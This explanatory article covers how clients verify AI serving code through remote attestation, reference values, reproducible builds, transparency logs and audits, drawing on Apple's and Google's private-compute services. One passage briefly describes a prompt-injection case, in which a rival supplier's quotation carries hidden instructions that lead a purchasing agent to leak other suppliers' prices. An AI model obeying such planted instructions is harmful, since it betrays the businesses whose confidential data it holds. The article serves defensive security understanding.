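# Operator-published hashes, independent rebuilders and auditors as vouchers for AI serving code

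## What does a client compare when it checks an AI service's code?

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party which software it has loaded. The processor takes a fingerprint of the software at start-up and signs it, and the distant party compares it with the fingerprint it expects. Companies that run AI models and agents can use this to show customers and trading partners which code handles their data. The comparison is only as informative as the expected fingerprint, which usually comes from the company being checked. Outsiders who compile the same code and auditors who read it can also vouch for that fingerprint.

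Suppose a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent, a language model with access to email and a database that requests quotations from suppliers, compares them and places orders. A supplier of steel parts keeps its discount schedule secret, but would let the agent calculate with the full schedule if promised that the manufacturer's staff would see only the final quotation. Before its server sends anything, the supplier wants to know which code will handle the prices, because that code might write every price to a log that the staff can open, or send the schedule to a rival and ask for lower prices.

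In this example, the manufacturer is the operator, which runs the AI service and usually writes its code, and the supplier's server is the client. The software at issue is the serving code, which includes everything from the operating system image to the program that loads the model and the scaffold that carries out its tool calls. The question is more pressing for agents than for a simple chat service. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) observe in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that agents gather sensitive context over many sessions, hold credentials and call outside services.

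### Hashes, source code and binaries

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, or digest, which is a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from a file of any length. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US federal specification for a family of these functions, calls them secure because it is infeasible to find a file that matches a given digest, or two different files with the same digest. Changing even one bit of a file almost certainly changes its digest. SHA-384, one of these functions, produces a digest of 96 hexadecimal characters, even for a whole operating system image.

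Matching digests therefore mean, for practical purposes, that the files are identical, and they carry no other information. The digest of a program that leaks prices looks as random as the digest of one that keeps them secret. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, traces this point to Sadeghi and Stüble, who in 2004 described a binary's digest as an identifier that does not guarantee what the program does.

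Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor runs, which people can read only with great effort. Serving code usually goes through several such steps. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes three: compiling the program, packing it with its libraries into a container image, and packaging that into the image that the protected machine will start. A Python program skips the compiler but still goes through the other two steps, and its image includes an interpreter and libraries that other people wrote. "Binary" here means the finished image with everything in it.

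### How the hardware measures code

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of memory that the hardware blocks everything else on the machine from accessing, including the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that lets one physical server host many virtual machines. Some TEEs isolate a single process, while others, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, isolate a whole virtual machine, which suits an agent made of many parts. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the memory of the graphics processor that runs the model.

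Forough and colleagues put the overhead of purely cryptographic methods for computing on encrypted data at two to four orders of magnitude, too much for interactive work with large models. They also cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market researcher IDC, in which 18% of organisations had TEE-based computing in production and 57% were piloting or testing it.

In the example, a TEE can keep the cloud provider and the manufacturer's administrators from reading the prices in memory. It doesn't restrain the serving code, which has to see the prices to use them. So the supplier needs to know what that code is, and the hardware helps by measuring it.

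Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, shows how this works on AMD's chips. As the hypervisor loads a virtual machine, a separate security processor takes each page of its memory and folds it into a running hash. Slightly simplified, the rule is

$$L_i = H(L_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{page}_i \,\|\, \text{metadata}_i)$$

where *H* is the hash function, the bars mean "joined to", and the metadata describes the page. Every value depends on all the pages before it, so a changed, missing or reordered page alters the final result. That result is the measurement. It differs from the ordinary hash of the image file on disk, and anyone who wants to predict it has to repeat the same page-by-page calculation with the same launch settings.

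The processor then puts the measurement into an attestation report and signs it. On AMD's chips, the signing key is derived from a secret unique to the chip and the version numbers of its firmware, and AMD issues a certificate for the key. The hypervisor can have the chip report an older firmware version than the one the chip is running, but never a newer one, so an operator cannot present unpatched firmware as patched.

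Products differ in how much software they measure. Intel TDX has five measurement registers, and software can extend four of them while the machine runs. AWS's manual for Nitro Enclaves, *Cryptographic attestation*, lists six measurements, with separate ones for the whole image, the kernel and the application. An enclave started in debug mode reports all zeros for them, and a client should refuse it.

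Containers require further checks, because the measurement at launch may cover only the software that starts the container. Imamura describes three comparisons that a client then needs to make. The launch measurement must match the expected container runtime and its policy engine, a second field in the attestation report must match the hash of a policy file, and the container digest in that file must match the expected container. A client that checked only the launch measurement would know which software starts containers on the machine, but it would know nothing about the agent inside the container.

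Model weights are often not part of the measured code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic image that fetches and decrypts the weights after it starts, so that one image can serve many models. The image's measurement identifies the serving code but not which model is answering. The database where the purchasing agent stores its quotations is probably outside the TEE, so the measurement covers the code that sends a price to the database but not what happens to the price there.

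### The check, step by step

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, gives the client three things to verify: the signature, the match with a trusted reference, and the freshness of the evidence. With the exchange of keys that a practical system also needs, the supplier's server would proceed roughly like this:

1. It sends the purchasing agent a nonce, an unpredictable number for one-time use.
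2. The serving code, inside the TEE, generates a pair of encryption keys. It hands the processor a digest of the nonce and the public key. The processor copies the digest into the attestation report next to the measurement and signs the whole.
3. The supplier's server follows the signature through the chain of certificates to the chip manufacturer, and checks that the firmware is recent enough.
4. It recomputes the digest from its own nonce and the public key it received, and looks for the same value in the report.
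5. It compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash it expects.
6. If everything agrees, it encrypts the prices so that only the holder of the matching private key can read them.

Contrast is a product for running containers in TEEs. On AMD hardware, its attestation reports carry a digest of the client's nonce and of the key that secures the connection, according to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*.

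The nonce prevents the manufacturer from replaying an old report from a machine that once ran the right code. The report must also contain the key, because otherwise the manufacturer could forward a genuine report from a machine running the right code and receive the prices on another machine.

A matching nonce proves that a report is fresh only in the sense that the processor signed it after the server sent its challenge. The measurement in the report may have been taken weeks earlier, when the virtual machine launched. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues warn of this gap between when a value is generated and when it is signed. A timestamp would not close the gap, and many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own to produce one.

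### Who supplies the reference value

The same document, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, sets out the field's standard vocabulary, usually called RATS. The attester is the system that produces evidence about its own state, here the virtual machine with the purchasing agent. The verifier appraises that evidence against a policy. The relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision, here whether to release the prices. The endorser, typically the hardware manufacturer, vouches that the attester can measure and sign reliably. The reference value provider supplies the values that the verifier compares with the measurement.

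One party can hold several of these roles. The supplier's server might appraise the evidence itself, which would make it both verifier and relying party. If it instead left the appraisal to an outside service, it would depend on that service's honesty as well as the chip maker's.

The operator is usually also the reference value provider. Imamura treats the developer of closed code and the reference value provider as the same party and uses the two terms interchangeably. The tools encourage this arrangement. Amazon's build command, for example, prints the expected measurements as soon as it makes an image, so whoever builds the image has them first.

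The arrangement made good sense in the setting Powell describes, where a customer rents a machine from a cloud provider it does not trust, has its own software image launched on it, and compares the measurement with the one it expects. The supplier in the example is checking software that somebody else built, so it has no expected value of its own. A value from the manufacturer is weak evidence, since the manufacturer can publish the hash of a leaky program as easily as that of a sound one.

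### From running code to good behaviour

Some notation makes the gap easier to see. Let *S* be the source code, *B* the binary built from it, *m(B)* the measurement that the hardware reports when it loads *B*, and *R* the set of reference values that the client accepts. Where a product reports several values, *m(B)* stands for all of them together. Once the signature, the nonce and the key have passed, the client accepts the service if

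$$m(B) \in R.$$

*R* is a set because an operator may have more than one acceptable version running, for instance halfway through an update. Birkholz and colleagues list both set membership and plain equality among the comparisons a policy may use. A hash should be removed from *R* when somebody finds a serious flaw in the version it identifies.

The supplier cares about what happens to its prices, and three links connect that to the hash. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026), a study of how often outsiders can rebuild TEE software, shows all three in one diagram.

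Attestation links the running code to *B*. If the manufacturer starts a different image, the measurement changes and the comparison fails. This link depends on the hardware, its maker and the hash function.

Rebuilding checks that *B* came from *S*. Without that check, the manufacturer could publish clean source code, add one line that copies out the discount schedule, and compile the altered version. The hardware would measure the altered binary correctly, and if the manufacturer had published the matching hash, the supplier's server would accept it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the same point about any party that controls the build alone, even when no intruder has touched the build machines. A rebuilder, someone other than the operator, can catch the extra line by compiling *S* and checking whether the result has the same measurement as *B*. This works only if the build is reproducible,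 meaning that the same source compiled under the same documented conditions always gives the same bytes.

Reviewers check whether *S* behaves well. The published source might, through carelessness or by design, write prices to a diagnostic log that leaves the TEE. Attestation and rebuilding would both succeed, and although the fault would be visible in the source, an auditor would have to read or test the code to find it. Even careful review of the serving code doesn't establish whether the model's judgement is good. Bicakci says that in grant evaluation, attestation can show which model and rubric processed an application but doesn't certify that the decision was good.

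With the source, the supplier could in principle do all this itself, but Wilde and colleagues accept that most end users lack both the time and the skill. They expect a few technically able people to inspect and compile the code and publish reference values that everyone else can rely on. A voucher is anyone a client relies on for a signed statement about a piece of code. An operator that signs its own hash is a voucher, as are rebuilders and auditors, though their statements concern different links. Rebuilders report that *S* compiles to *B*, possibly without having read *S*. Auditors approve *S* itself and may never have compiled it.

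## What does a match with the operator's own hash prove?

The client's tests of the signature, the nonce and the measurement combine into one condition for accepting an AI service:

$$\text{accept} \iff \text{valid signature} \;\wedge\; \text{fresh nonce} \;\wedge\; m(B) \in R$$

The operator cannot forge the signature or predict the nonce. But if it also writes *R*, it can pass the last test with any program. It compiles a binary *B*, calculates *m(B)* and adds the result to the list, which makes $m(B) \in R$ true. The test doesn't check the source code or what *B* does with data. Acceptance therefore shows that genuine hardware loaded a program on the operator's list, but not what that program does.

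### Honest code and leaky code

Suppose first that the manufacturer with the purchasing agent is honest. Its programmers write code that uses a supplier's prices in a calculation and then erases them. They build the image and publish its measurement. The supplier's server runs its checks, finds the measurement on the manufacturer's list and sends the supplier's discount schedule.

Now suppose that the programmers add one line, which copies every price to a file outside the TEE where the purchasing staff can read it. They build the image again and publish the new measurement. The supplier's server goes through the same steps:

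| Check by the supplier's server | Honest image | Image that copies prices |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid, from a genuine chip | Valid, from a genuine chip |
| Nonce and key | Match | Match |
| Measurement | On the manufacturer's list | On the manufacturer's list |
| Result | Server sends the prices | Server sends the prices |

The two measurements differ, but the supplier cannot tell which belongs to the honest image. If it put the chance that the manufacturer would cheat at one in ten before the check, it should keep that estimate afterwards, because a cheating manufacturer would pass as surely as an honest one. The manufacturer could even list both measurements, then run the honest image when an auditor visits and the other for suppliers.

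The standard RATS model doesn't cover this case, because it treats the reference value provider as trustworthy. Imamura drops that assumption and considers a malicious developer who may present forged or outdated reference values. If the image is public, a client can at least calculate the measurement itself, but if the code is closed, the client has to trust the developer for everything except the hash.

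A correct measurement can cover software that gives the operator access to the machine. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests AI services in TEEs every day, describes models on the RedPill service that started from a development version of the operating system in May 2026. A start-up script gave the operator a remote login with full administrator rights. The measurement covered that script, and the automated checks of the nonce, the hardware report and the configuration hash all succeeded. Somebody had to read the script to find the login, and no check by the client could remove it. The registry doesn't report that anyone misused the login. At another provider, NEAR AI, the gateway's list of allowed hashes was unset, so its *R* in effect contained every program, and the gateway accepted any TDX virtual machine with up-to-date firmware.

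### Who writes the list at Apple and Google

Large companies write *R* themselves. When an AI task is too heavy for an Apple device, the device sends it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute service, which now also runs in Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, devices will trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved, wherever it runs.

In Google's counterpart, Private AI Compute, servers receive their credentials only after the system has checked the servers against "internal reference values", according to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). A review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), explains how a phone depends on this check. The phone holds a public key, and a Google key store uses the matching private key only on behalf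 of a server with a valid token. Borg Prime, the program that schedules all tasks on Google's network, issues that token after it has verified the server's attestation. So Google runs the service, sets the reference values and does the comparison.

### Which attackers the match stops

If an outside intruder breaks into the manufacturer's cloud account and starts a different image, the check fails because the new measurement isn't on the list. A fake server without a TEE fails because it lacks the required signature. The match doesn't help against an intruder who exploits a bug to take over the right program while it is running, since the measurement is taken at launch. Agents are open to a related attack in which a rival supplier could hide instructions in its quotation that lead the model to reveal other suppliers' prices. The serving code would not change. Bicakci lists hidden instructions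 as a threat to AI-assisted grant evaluation and adds a separate screening step for them.

The cloud host cannot swap the image unnoticed either, and the TEE keeps the host's administrators from reading the memory. But the host's physical access to the machine is a weakness. Imamura points to TEE.fail, in which researchers extracted signing keys by tapping the memory bus with equipment that cost less than a thousand dollars. With such a key, a host could run code that leaks data and sign a report showing the expected measurement. IETF's *RFC 9334*, the RATS document, gives the same warning about any compromise of these keys. A manufacturer that ran the purchasing agent in its own building would have both physical access and a motive to use it this way.

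The match works best against employees who can start machines and replace images but cannot add to *R*. Anderson and colleagues say the main goal of Google's design is to keep user data from a rogue administrator of this kind, even one who controls the hypervisor on any number of servers. They concluded that exposing the data would take a decision by Google as a whole. Their review left out the underlying AMD-based TEE platform, so this conclusion assumes that the platform works. The match also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying a test version that logs everything, as long as nobody has put that version on the list.

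A release engineer who can publish hashes, however, could carry out the whole price-copying scheme alone. The manufacturer can require several colleagues to approve each release, but the supplier's server cannot verify that they did.

A build server can be compromised even if everybody at the manufacturer is honest. An intruder inserts the copying line during compilation, the build tool calculates the measurement of the altered image, and the manufacturer publishes it in good faith, so the supplier's check succeeds. *Kettle* (2026), a design for building software inside TEEs, lists what a client has to trust in a conventional build: the cloud provider's software, its operators, its other tenants and the build pipeline.

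The match does not stop the operator from leaking user data. Anderson and colleagues describe how Google could have Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens to a modified frontend server, which would send a copy of the user data elsewhere. They call Google's power to do this unavoidable, because Google designs the chips that run its models and could build a leak into the hardware. This argument doesn't apply to the purchasing agent, which runs on other companies' chips. The manufacturer's power comes from writing *R*, and a supplier can reduce it by requiring other vouchers.

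For this purpose, an honest operator under legal compulsion is no different from a dishonest one. If a court ordered the manufacturer to release altered code, the hash of that code would pass like any other. Anderson and colleagues discuss only a narrower order, which would force Google to work with Cloudflare or Fastly, whose relays hide users' network addresses, to find out who sent a request. They expect that Google's plans to attest its running binaries will probably make even this detectable. That would require someone outside Google to be able to recognise an altered binary. The match does hinder such orders in one way. If the honest code has already erased the prices, the manufacturer has none to hand over, and capturing future prices requires a new image with a new hash.

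### The hash as a commitment

A published hash has some value even if the operator is dishonest, because it ties the manufacturer to one exact image. Suppose the supplier keeps the attestation report and the manufacturer's signed hash, and a former employee later leaks the image containing the copying line. The supplier can then measure the leaked image and show that this code received its prices. If the manufacturer had only promised confidentiality, it could deny ever having run the code.

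The signature matters because a company can quietly edit a list on its website. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, a guide that accompanies an open-source program for running transparency logs, requires claimants to sign every claim so that they cannot alter or disown it later. But the signature helps the supplier only if the image is discovered, and the manufacturer has strong reason to keep a leaky image secret.

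### Project Oak's endorsements

Google's Project Oak, which develops open-source software for processing personal data in TEEs, replaces the bare hash with a signed statement called an endorsement. (In RATS, the word usually refers to the chip maker's assurances about its hardware.) Binder's *Binary Transparency via Endorsements* describes an endorsement as a statement written in in-toto, a common format for software metadata. The statement makes claims about a binary's properties and expires after a set time. The developer signs it and records the signature in Rekor, a public transparency log. Binder adds that the claims should be falsifiable, meaning there is a clear process for disproving them.

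With endorsements, a client no longer needs a fixed list. It needs the operator's public key, and the set of acceptable hashes at time *t* becomes

$$R_t = \{\,h : \text{the operator has signed an endorsement of } h \text{ that is valid at } t\,\}.$$

This makes updates easy, since the operator can add a version without contacting its clients. It also limits how long clients accept a flawed version, because they will reject it once the manufacturer stops renewing its endorsement and the last endorsement expires.

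In a 2023 blog post, Google explained how the Oak team issues endorsements for its runtime, the base software on which applications run inside the TEE. A build tool first writes a provenance statement, a signed record of how it made the binary. The release process checks this record, for instance by comparing the build command with a list of permitted terms. The team can sign an endorsement only if the checks succeed, using a key that nobody else can use. The client verifies the signature, confirms that the endorsement is in the log, and compares the endorsement's hash with the one in the attestation report.

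These checks make some attacks on the build harder, because an intruder who changed the build command would also have to get past the provenance check. They offer less protection against the operator, whose own staff run the checks and hold the key. A manufacturer that adopted the same procedure could sign an endorsement for its price-copying image without checking anything.

Anderson and colleagues also reviewed how outsiders could trace Private AI Compute's endorsements back to source code. Google's demonstration data listed no required claims, so the verification tool didn't check whether an endorsement contained any. It also didn't check that the log contained the endorsement. The instructions didn't explain how to recognise a genuine signing key, so an endorsement signed with an attacker's key would also have passed. Auditors needed access to Google's internal systems, so only people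 Google had admitted could verify anything. Google told the reviewers that the method was still in development, and the Oak team has since set up a new log for the service, according to the speaker's biography for the Transparency.dev Summit's *Git-ratchet* talk. The findings still show that a signed, unexpired endorsement can contain very little that anyone could test.

### Claims that an outsider can disprove

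*A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability* (Laurie, Santoro and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim highly falsifiable if an evaluator can easily devise and run tests that would find a definite counterexample. It is an individual draft by Google employees and has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft treats the company that develops and deploys a service as untrusted, which the standard RATS model does not.

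Some claims are too vague to test. OpenSSF's *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026) gives the example "Vim is better than Emacs", which compares two text editors. "The agent handles prices responsibly" is also too vague. But "The serving code never writes a supplier's price outside the TEE" can be tested, because a single price written outside the TEE would disprove it.

An outsider may be unable to test even a precisely worded claim. Sigsum's *Claimant model* describes a publisher who claims that some data has a certain hash and that nobody else produced the data. Only the publisher can check that nobody else produced it. If an intruder used the publisher's signing key, others would see a valid signature, and only the publisher could recognise that the hash wasn't its own. Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model* gives examples of claims that others can help check. Anyone who can read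 the log entries for a phone's software updates can spot a repeated version number, and a security firm could analyse an update for malware, though it would need the update itself, not just the hash.

The claim about the purchasing agent's prices could therefore be disproved in principle, but the supplier has little chance of doing so while both source and binary stay secret. Private AI Compute has had the same problem. Google publishes digests of the server binaries in a ledger before they handle traffic. But *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for serving language models in TEEs, calls the service's assurances hard to verify because the code is closed and no binary is available to inspect. Apple says it will publish all its binaries for the expanded service.

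In their draft, Laurie and colleagues grade the evidence behind a claim from 1 to 5. Level 1 requires a digest in a public log, level 2 adds a binary that outsiders can run in a test environment, level 3 requires the complete source code, level 4 adds a reproducible build, and level 5 requires a machine-checked proof. Operators grade themselves, and independent evaluators are supposed to confirm the result. With level 1 evidence, an outsider could discover that a service runs a binary missing from the log, but couldn't examine a listed binary for leaks. Even at levels 2 to 4, a claim that nobody has disproved may still be false, because tests can reveal a backdoor but, as Laurie and colleagues note, can't rule one out.

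It also matters when a false claim is discovered. Trillian's guide describes clients who act on a claim at once and leave the checking for later, and clients who wait until somebody has verified it. It recommends more verification as the possible loss grows. The first approach relies on somebody to penalise false claims, as browser makers do when they stop trusting a company that issues bad website certificates. The supplier could stop dealing with the manufacturer or take it to court, but neither would make the discount schedule secret again.

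## What do a public log and published binaries add?

An operator that keeps its hashes on its own website can show one list to a supplier and another to an auditor. A transparency log is a growing public record that nobody can alter or shorten without detection. If clients accept only logged hashes, the operator has to show everyone the same list. The operator can also publish the binaries behind the hashes so that outsiders can examine the code. Apple does both for Private Cloud Compute.

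### How a log proves what it contains

Transparency logs commonly store their entries in a Merkle tree. The log software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and carries on until one hash remains, the root. The IETF, in a draft standard for logs of encryption keys, defines the value of each parent in the tree as the hash of its two children's combined values. Take a log with eight entries and write $h_{a:b}$ for the hash that covers entries *a* to *b*. The last two levels are then

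$$h_{1:4} = H(h_{1:2} \,\|\, h_{3:4}), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{1:4} \,\|\, h_{5:8}).$$

A change to any entry changes the root. The log signs the root, usually together with the number of entries, and OpenSSF calls the signed result a checkpoint.

If the hash of the purchasing agent's image is entry 3, the supplier's server can confirm this without downloading the log. It requests an inclusion proof, here the three hashes $h_4$, $h_{1:2}$ and $h_{5:8}$. The server hashes the entry and combines the result with $h_4$ to get $h_{3:4}$. It combines that with $h_{1:2}$ to get $h_{1:4}$, and that with $h_{5:8}$ to get the root. If this root equals the one in the checkpoint, the entry is in the log. A proof contains one hash per level of the tree, or about $\log_2 n$ hashes for *n* entries, so doubling the size of the log adds one hash. A log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, which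 is 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long.

A consistency proof shows that a newer checkpoint extends an older one. Say the supplier's server kept a checkpoint from when the log had four entries, with the root $h_{1:4}$. The log now has eight entries and supplies $h_{5:8}$. The server combines the two hashes and compares the result with the new root. If somebody had changed or deleted one of the first four entries, the two wouldn't match. Logs whose size isn't a power of two need a few more hashes, but the proof stays short.

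The server can verify both proofs without looking at any other entry. Monitors download every new entry and look for anything suspicious. Google's *Transparent Logging* calls a log read-transparent if any outsider can read it and request proofs, and write-transparent if any outsider can add entries. Google also mentions that reading may need to be restricted because a log of binaries may include packages that are not ready for the public. If a manufacturer closed its log for this reason, only its own staff could monitor it.

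### What a log entry commits the operator to

If the supplier's server accepts only logged measurements, as Project Oak's clients do, the manufacturer can still log the image that copies prices. But it can't secretly use that image on one supplier, because the log entry stays visible to every other supplier and to auditors. If an operator showed an auditor the image that doesn't copy prices and ran the other for suppliers, both hashes would be in the log, and the auditor could ask to see the second image.

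A public log also benefits honest operators. If an intruder stole the manufacturer's signing key and signed the hash of an altered image, clients would reject the image until its hash appeared in the log, where the manufacturer's own monitor would find a release that the company never made.

Engineers started the first public certificate log in 2013, after intruders compromised DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates for websites. Chrome began to require logging in 2015, and all major browsers now do so, according to OpenSSF. Similar logs cover the firmware of Google's Pixel phones and packages for the Go programming language. False certificates are easy to spot, though, because a website's owner knows which certificates it ordered, whereas a supplier that sees a new hash from the manufacturer has nothing to compare it with.

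Logging a claim doesn't make it true. OpenSSF gives the example of a person who logs every meal for a nutritionist. The log prevents later edits, but the person can lie from the start, and OpenSSF puts question marks where it would name a verifier. The bare hash of a secret binary is almost as hard to check. Monitors can count the manufacturer's releases, but they can't tell whether any of them leaks prices.

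### Split views and witnesses

All this assumes that everybody sees the same log. A manufacturer that ran its own log could keep two copies, identical for the first thousand entries, then add the honest image's hash to one and the leaky image's hash to the other. It could show the first copy to monitors and the second to the supplier. Every proof the supplier requested would succeed, because the second copy is a proper Merkle tree with a valid signature. This is called a split view. Apple requires that the certificate logs its devices trust not present conflicting views at different times or to different parties.

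Once the manufacturer has split the log, it has to keep the supplier on the second copy permanently, because no consistency proof can connect a checkpoint from one branch with a later checkpoint from the other. If the supplier and a monitor compared checkpoints, they would find two different signed roots for the same number of entries, which would prove the deception to anyone. IETF's *Key Transparency* (2023), an earlier draft, considers clients that can communicate with each other without interference from the log, or that contact the log anonymously. Anonymity helps because the manufacturer wouldn't know whom to deceive. But the draft doesn't assume that clients always have such channels.

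Outside parties called witnesses make this comparison routinely. Each witness remembers the last checkpoint it signed and requires a consistency proof from that checkpoint to the new one before signing again. An honest witness will therefore never sign checkpoints on both branches. The supplier's server holds the public keys of *n* witnesses and rejects any checkpoint signed by fewer than *k* of them.

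To maintain a split view, the manufacturer then needs *k* signatures on each branch. Any two groups of *k* witnesses out of *n* have at least

$$2k - n$$

members in common, and every common member must have broken the rule. If the supplier requires three signatures from five witnesses, a single dishonest witness may be enough. If it requires four, at least three must be dishonest, but then the log can't publish a usable checkpoint when two witnesses are offline.

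Witnessing takes few resources because a witness handles a few hashes per checkpoint and never has to read the entries. Its signature is therefore no evidence about what the logged software does.

### From hashes to binaries

If the manufacturer publishes the image itself, outsiders can calculate *m(B)* from it and study the program that receives the prices. Google's ledger for Private AI Compute contains only digests, so outsiders can do neither.

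The difficulty of the study depends partly on the programming language. Python code stays fairly readable inside an image unless the operator disguises it. Compiled code, such as Apple's Swift programs, has to be reverse-engineered, which means working back from machine instructions to what the programmer intended. Developers often also remove the function and variable names, called symbols, that would help a reader find the part that handles prices.

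Some promises are about behaviour that clients cannot observe. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) point out that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to forget a request, so deletion depends on the software. They built a tool for sending their own questions to Apple's service and found that its answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with Apple's promise to store nothing, but somebody would have to examine the code to rule out that the server saves requests without letting them affect later answers.

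### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

In June 2024, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* announced a design in which a device uses the public log to decide which servers can read its request. When an iPhone needs the service, a load balancer offers it a small set of servers, which Apple calls nodes. The phone checks each node's certificate and compares its attested measurements with the releases in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only nodes that pass both checks can read it, even if a node running unlogged software receives it.

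Apple also limits its own ability to direct a particular user's requests to particular nodes. Another company's relay hides the phone's network address, and the phone proves its right to use the service with a credential that doesn't identify the user. To spy on one person, Apple would have to log a malicious release and run it on many nodes, which would increase the risk of discovery. The purchasing agent lacks this protection because the manufacturer knows which supplier is sending prices, and could run a logged but leaky image for that supplier alone.

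Apple promises to publish the image of every production release within 90 days of its entry in the log, or once the relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner. The phone checks only that a release is listed, so people may use a release for weeks before outsiders can inspect its image. But the log entry fixes the image's measurement in advance, so if Apple later published a cleaned-up image, it wouldn't match the log. Researchers would also notice if the image of a logged release never appeared.

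In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* opened the research tools to everyone. They include a virtual environment where researchers with a suitable Mac can download a release, start it, send it requests and modify it. The applications run as they do on a real node, but Apple adapted the kernel and the start-up process, and researchers get demonstration models instead of the production model. Apple also published source code for selected components under a limited-use licence. One of them, splunkloggingd, filters the logs that leave a node, so a fault like the purchasing agent's leaky diagnostic log would occur there. Apple's disclosure is at level 2 of the five-level scale that Laurie and colleagues propose, because level 3 requires the complete source.

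Apple offered up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code on a node, up to $250,000 for remote access to users' request data outside the protected system, and up to $100,000 for running code that the attestation doesn't cover.

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security company Sentry, describes a flaw that one of its researchers found in the program that sets up nodes when they start. Apple paid $150,000 for the finding. The flaw let an attacker write files with full administrator rights and, in the researcher's demonstration, divert a node's telemetry, including data about inference, to an outside server. The researcher worked in Apple's virtual environment, and the published source showed that a function meant to check part of the configuration was empty. Comparing hashes could not have revealed the flaw, because it was in genuine Apple software. An outsider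 found it because Apple had published the program and part of its source.

The design still relies largely on Apple to certify its servers honestly. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a review that the security firm wrote within days of the 2024 announcement, called the design excellent but noted that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. A dishonest Apple could in principle certify a node that reports a false measurement. Apple's safeguards against this are procedural. An outside observer monitors the inspection of servers before they receive certificates, and Apple commissioned a member firm of Ernst & Young to examine its controls over the provisioning system. The published report for the year to April 2026 (Apple, 2026) covers how servers enter the fleet and doesn't assess the serving code.

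Apple's 2024 announcements don't mention outside witnesses for the public log, although the research tools can check the log's consistency. Dittmar and colleagues note that users can also review the software record on their own devices. A release that appeared in a user's record but not in the public log would be evidence of a split view.

### The extension to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and tool use by agents. The nodes there combine Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's own servers still run alongside them, according to InfoQ (2026).

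The new hardware changes who signs the evidence. Apple says attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised, so one dishonest or careless chip maker shouldn't be able to defeat it. This reduces the dependence on Apple's keys that Trail of Bits noted. But Google now has physical access to the machines. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone, and it keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the fleet.

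The promise of transparency also covers the software beneath the virtual machines. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Google and Apple developed an open-source host stack for outsiders to inspect. According to *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (Converge Digest, 2026), Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, described at a conference that month an environment in which attestation covers both this host software and the guest system above it.

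Apple said the service would move gradually towards the complete set of protections during a summer preview, but did not specify which would come late. By early July, it had added a pop-up for AI features that send data to Google Cloud (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*). People who used those features during the preview may therefore have sent requests before every protection was in place.

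Besides the binaries for the Google nodes, Apple promised research tools, access to live nodes in a research mode, and an updated security guide later in 2026. The guide has changed since then. *Change record* (2026), from the document-tracking service ConductAtlas, lists a revision on 7 July that added 45 sentences and another change on 14 August. But the contents list that ConductAtlas captured in July names neither Google Cloud nor Nvidia, and still describes the hardware as custom-built servers. In mid-August, the June announcement was still the latest post about Apple's service on its security blog. As of early December 2026, Apple is not known to have released the promised guide update or the tools for the Google nodes, though it may have done so without an announcement, as it did with the July revision.

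### Inspecting binaries that outsiders can't rebuild

flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical blog post, argues that nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source is what runs on a node, because there is no reproducible build. It compares this with a finding from an audit of WhatsApp's AI service.

Apple's documents support the factual part of the criticism. In them, Apple promises to publish every production binary but only a subset of the security-critical source, so outsiders can't build a complete image from source. It doesn't promise reproducible builds for the published components either. Dittmar and colleagues report that researchers can't reproduce the builds and that the binaries contain no symbols.

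The same researchers found a case where the published source code gave a wrong impression of the service. Each request contains a token that shows the device is entitled to use Private Cloud Compute. In the published code, the node verifies the token's signature, but when the researchers overwrote the signature with zeros, Apple's live nodes still answered. This didn't let strangers in, because a request also needs a valid one-time token. Apple clarified its documentation but didn't change the check.

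The binary may still have matched the source. Apple's guide mentions properties that Apple can configure at runtime, and one of these might have switched the check off. If so, even a perfect rebuild would not have revealed the problem, and finding it would have required testing the live service or inspecting its configuration.

Apple's documents don't address the criticism directly, but they imply a reply. Researchers who examine *B* don't need to know that it came from *S*, because the attestation and the log already connect *B* to the running node. They can use the published source as a guide, as long as they confirm in the binary whatever they conclude from the source.

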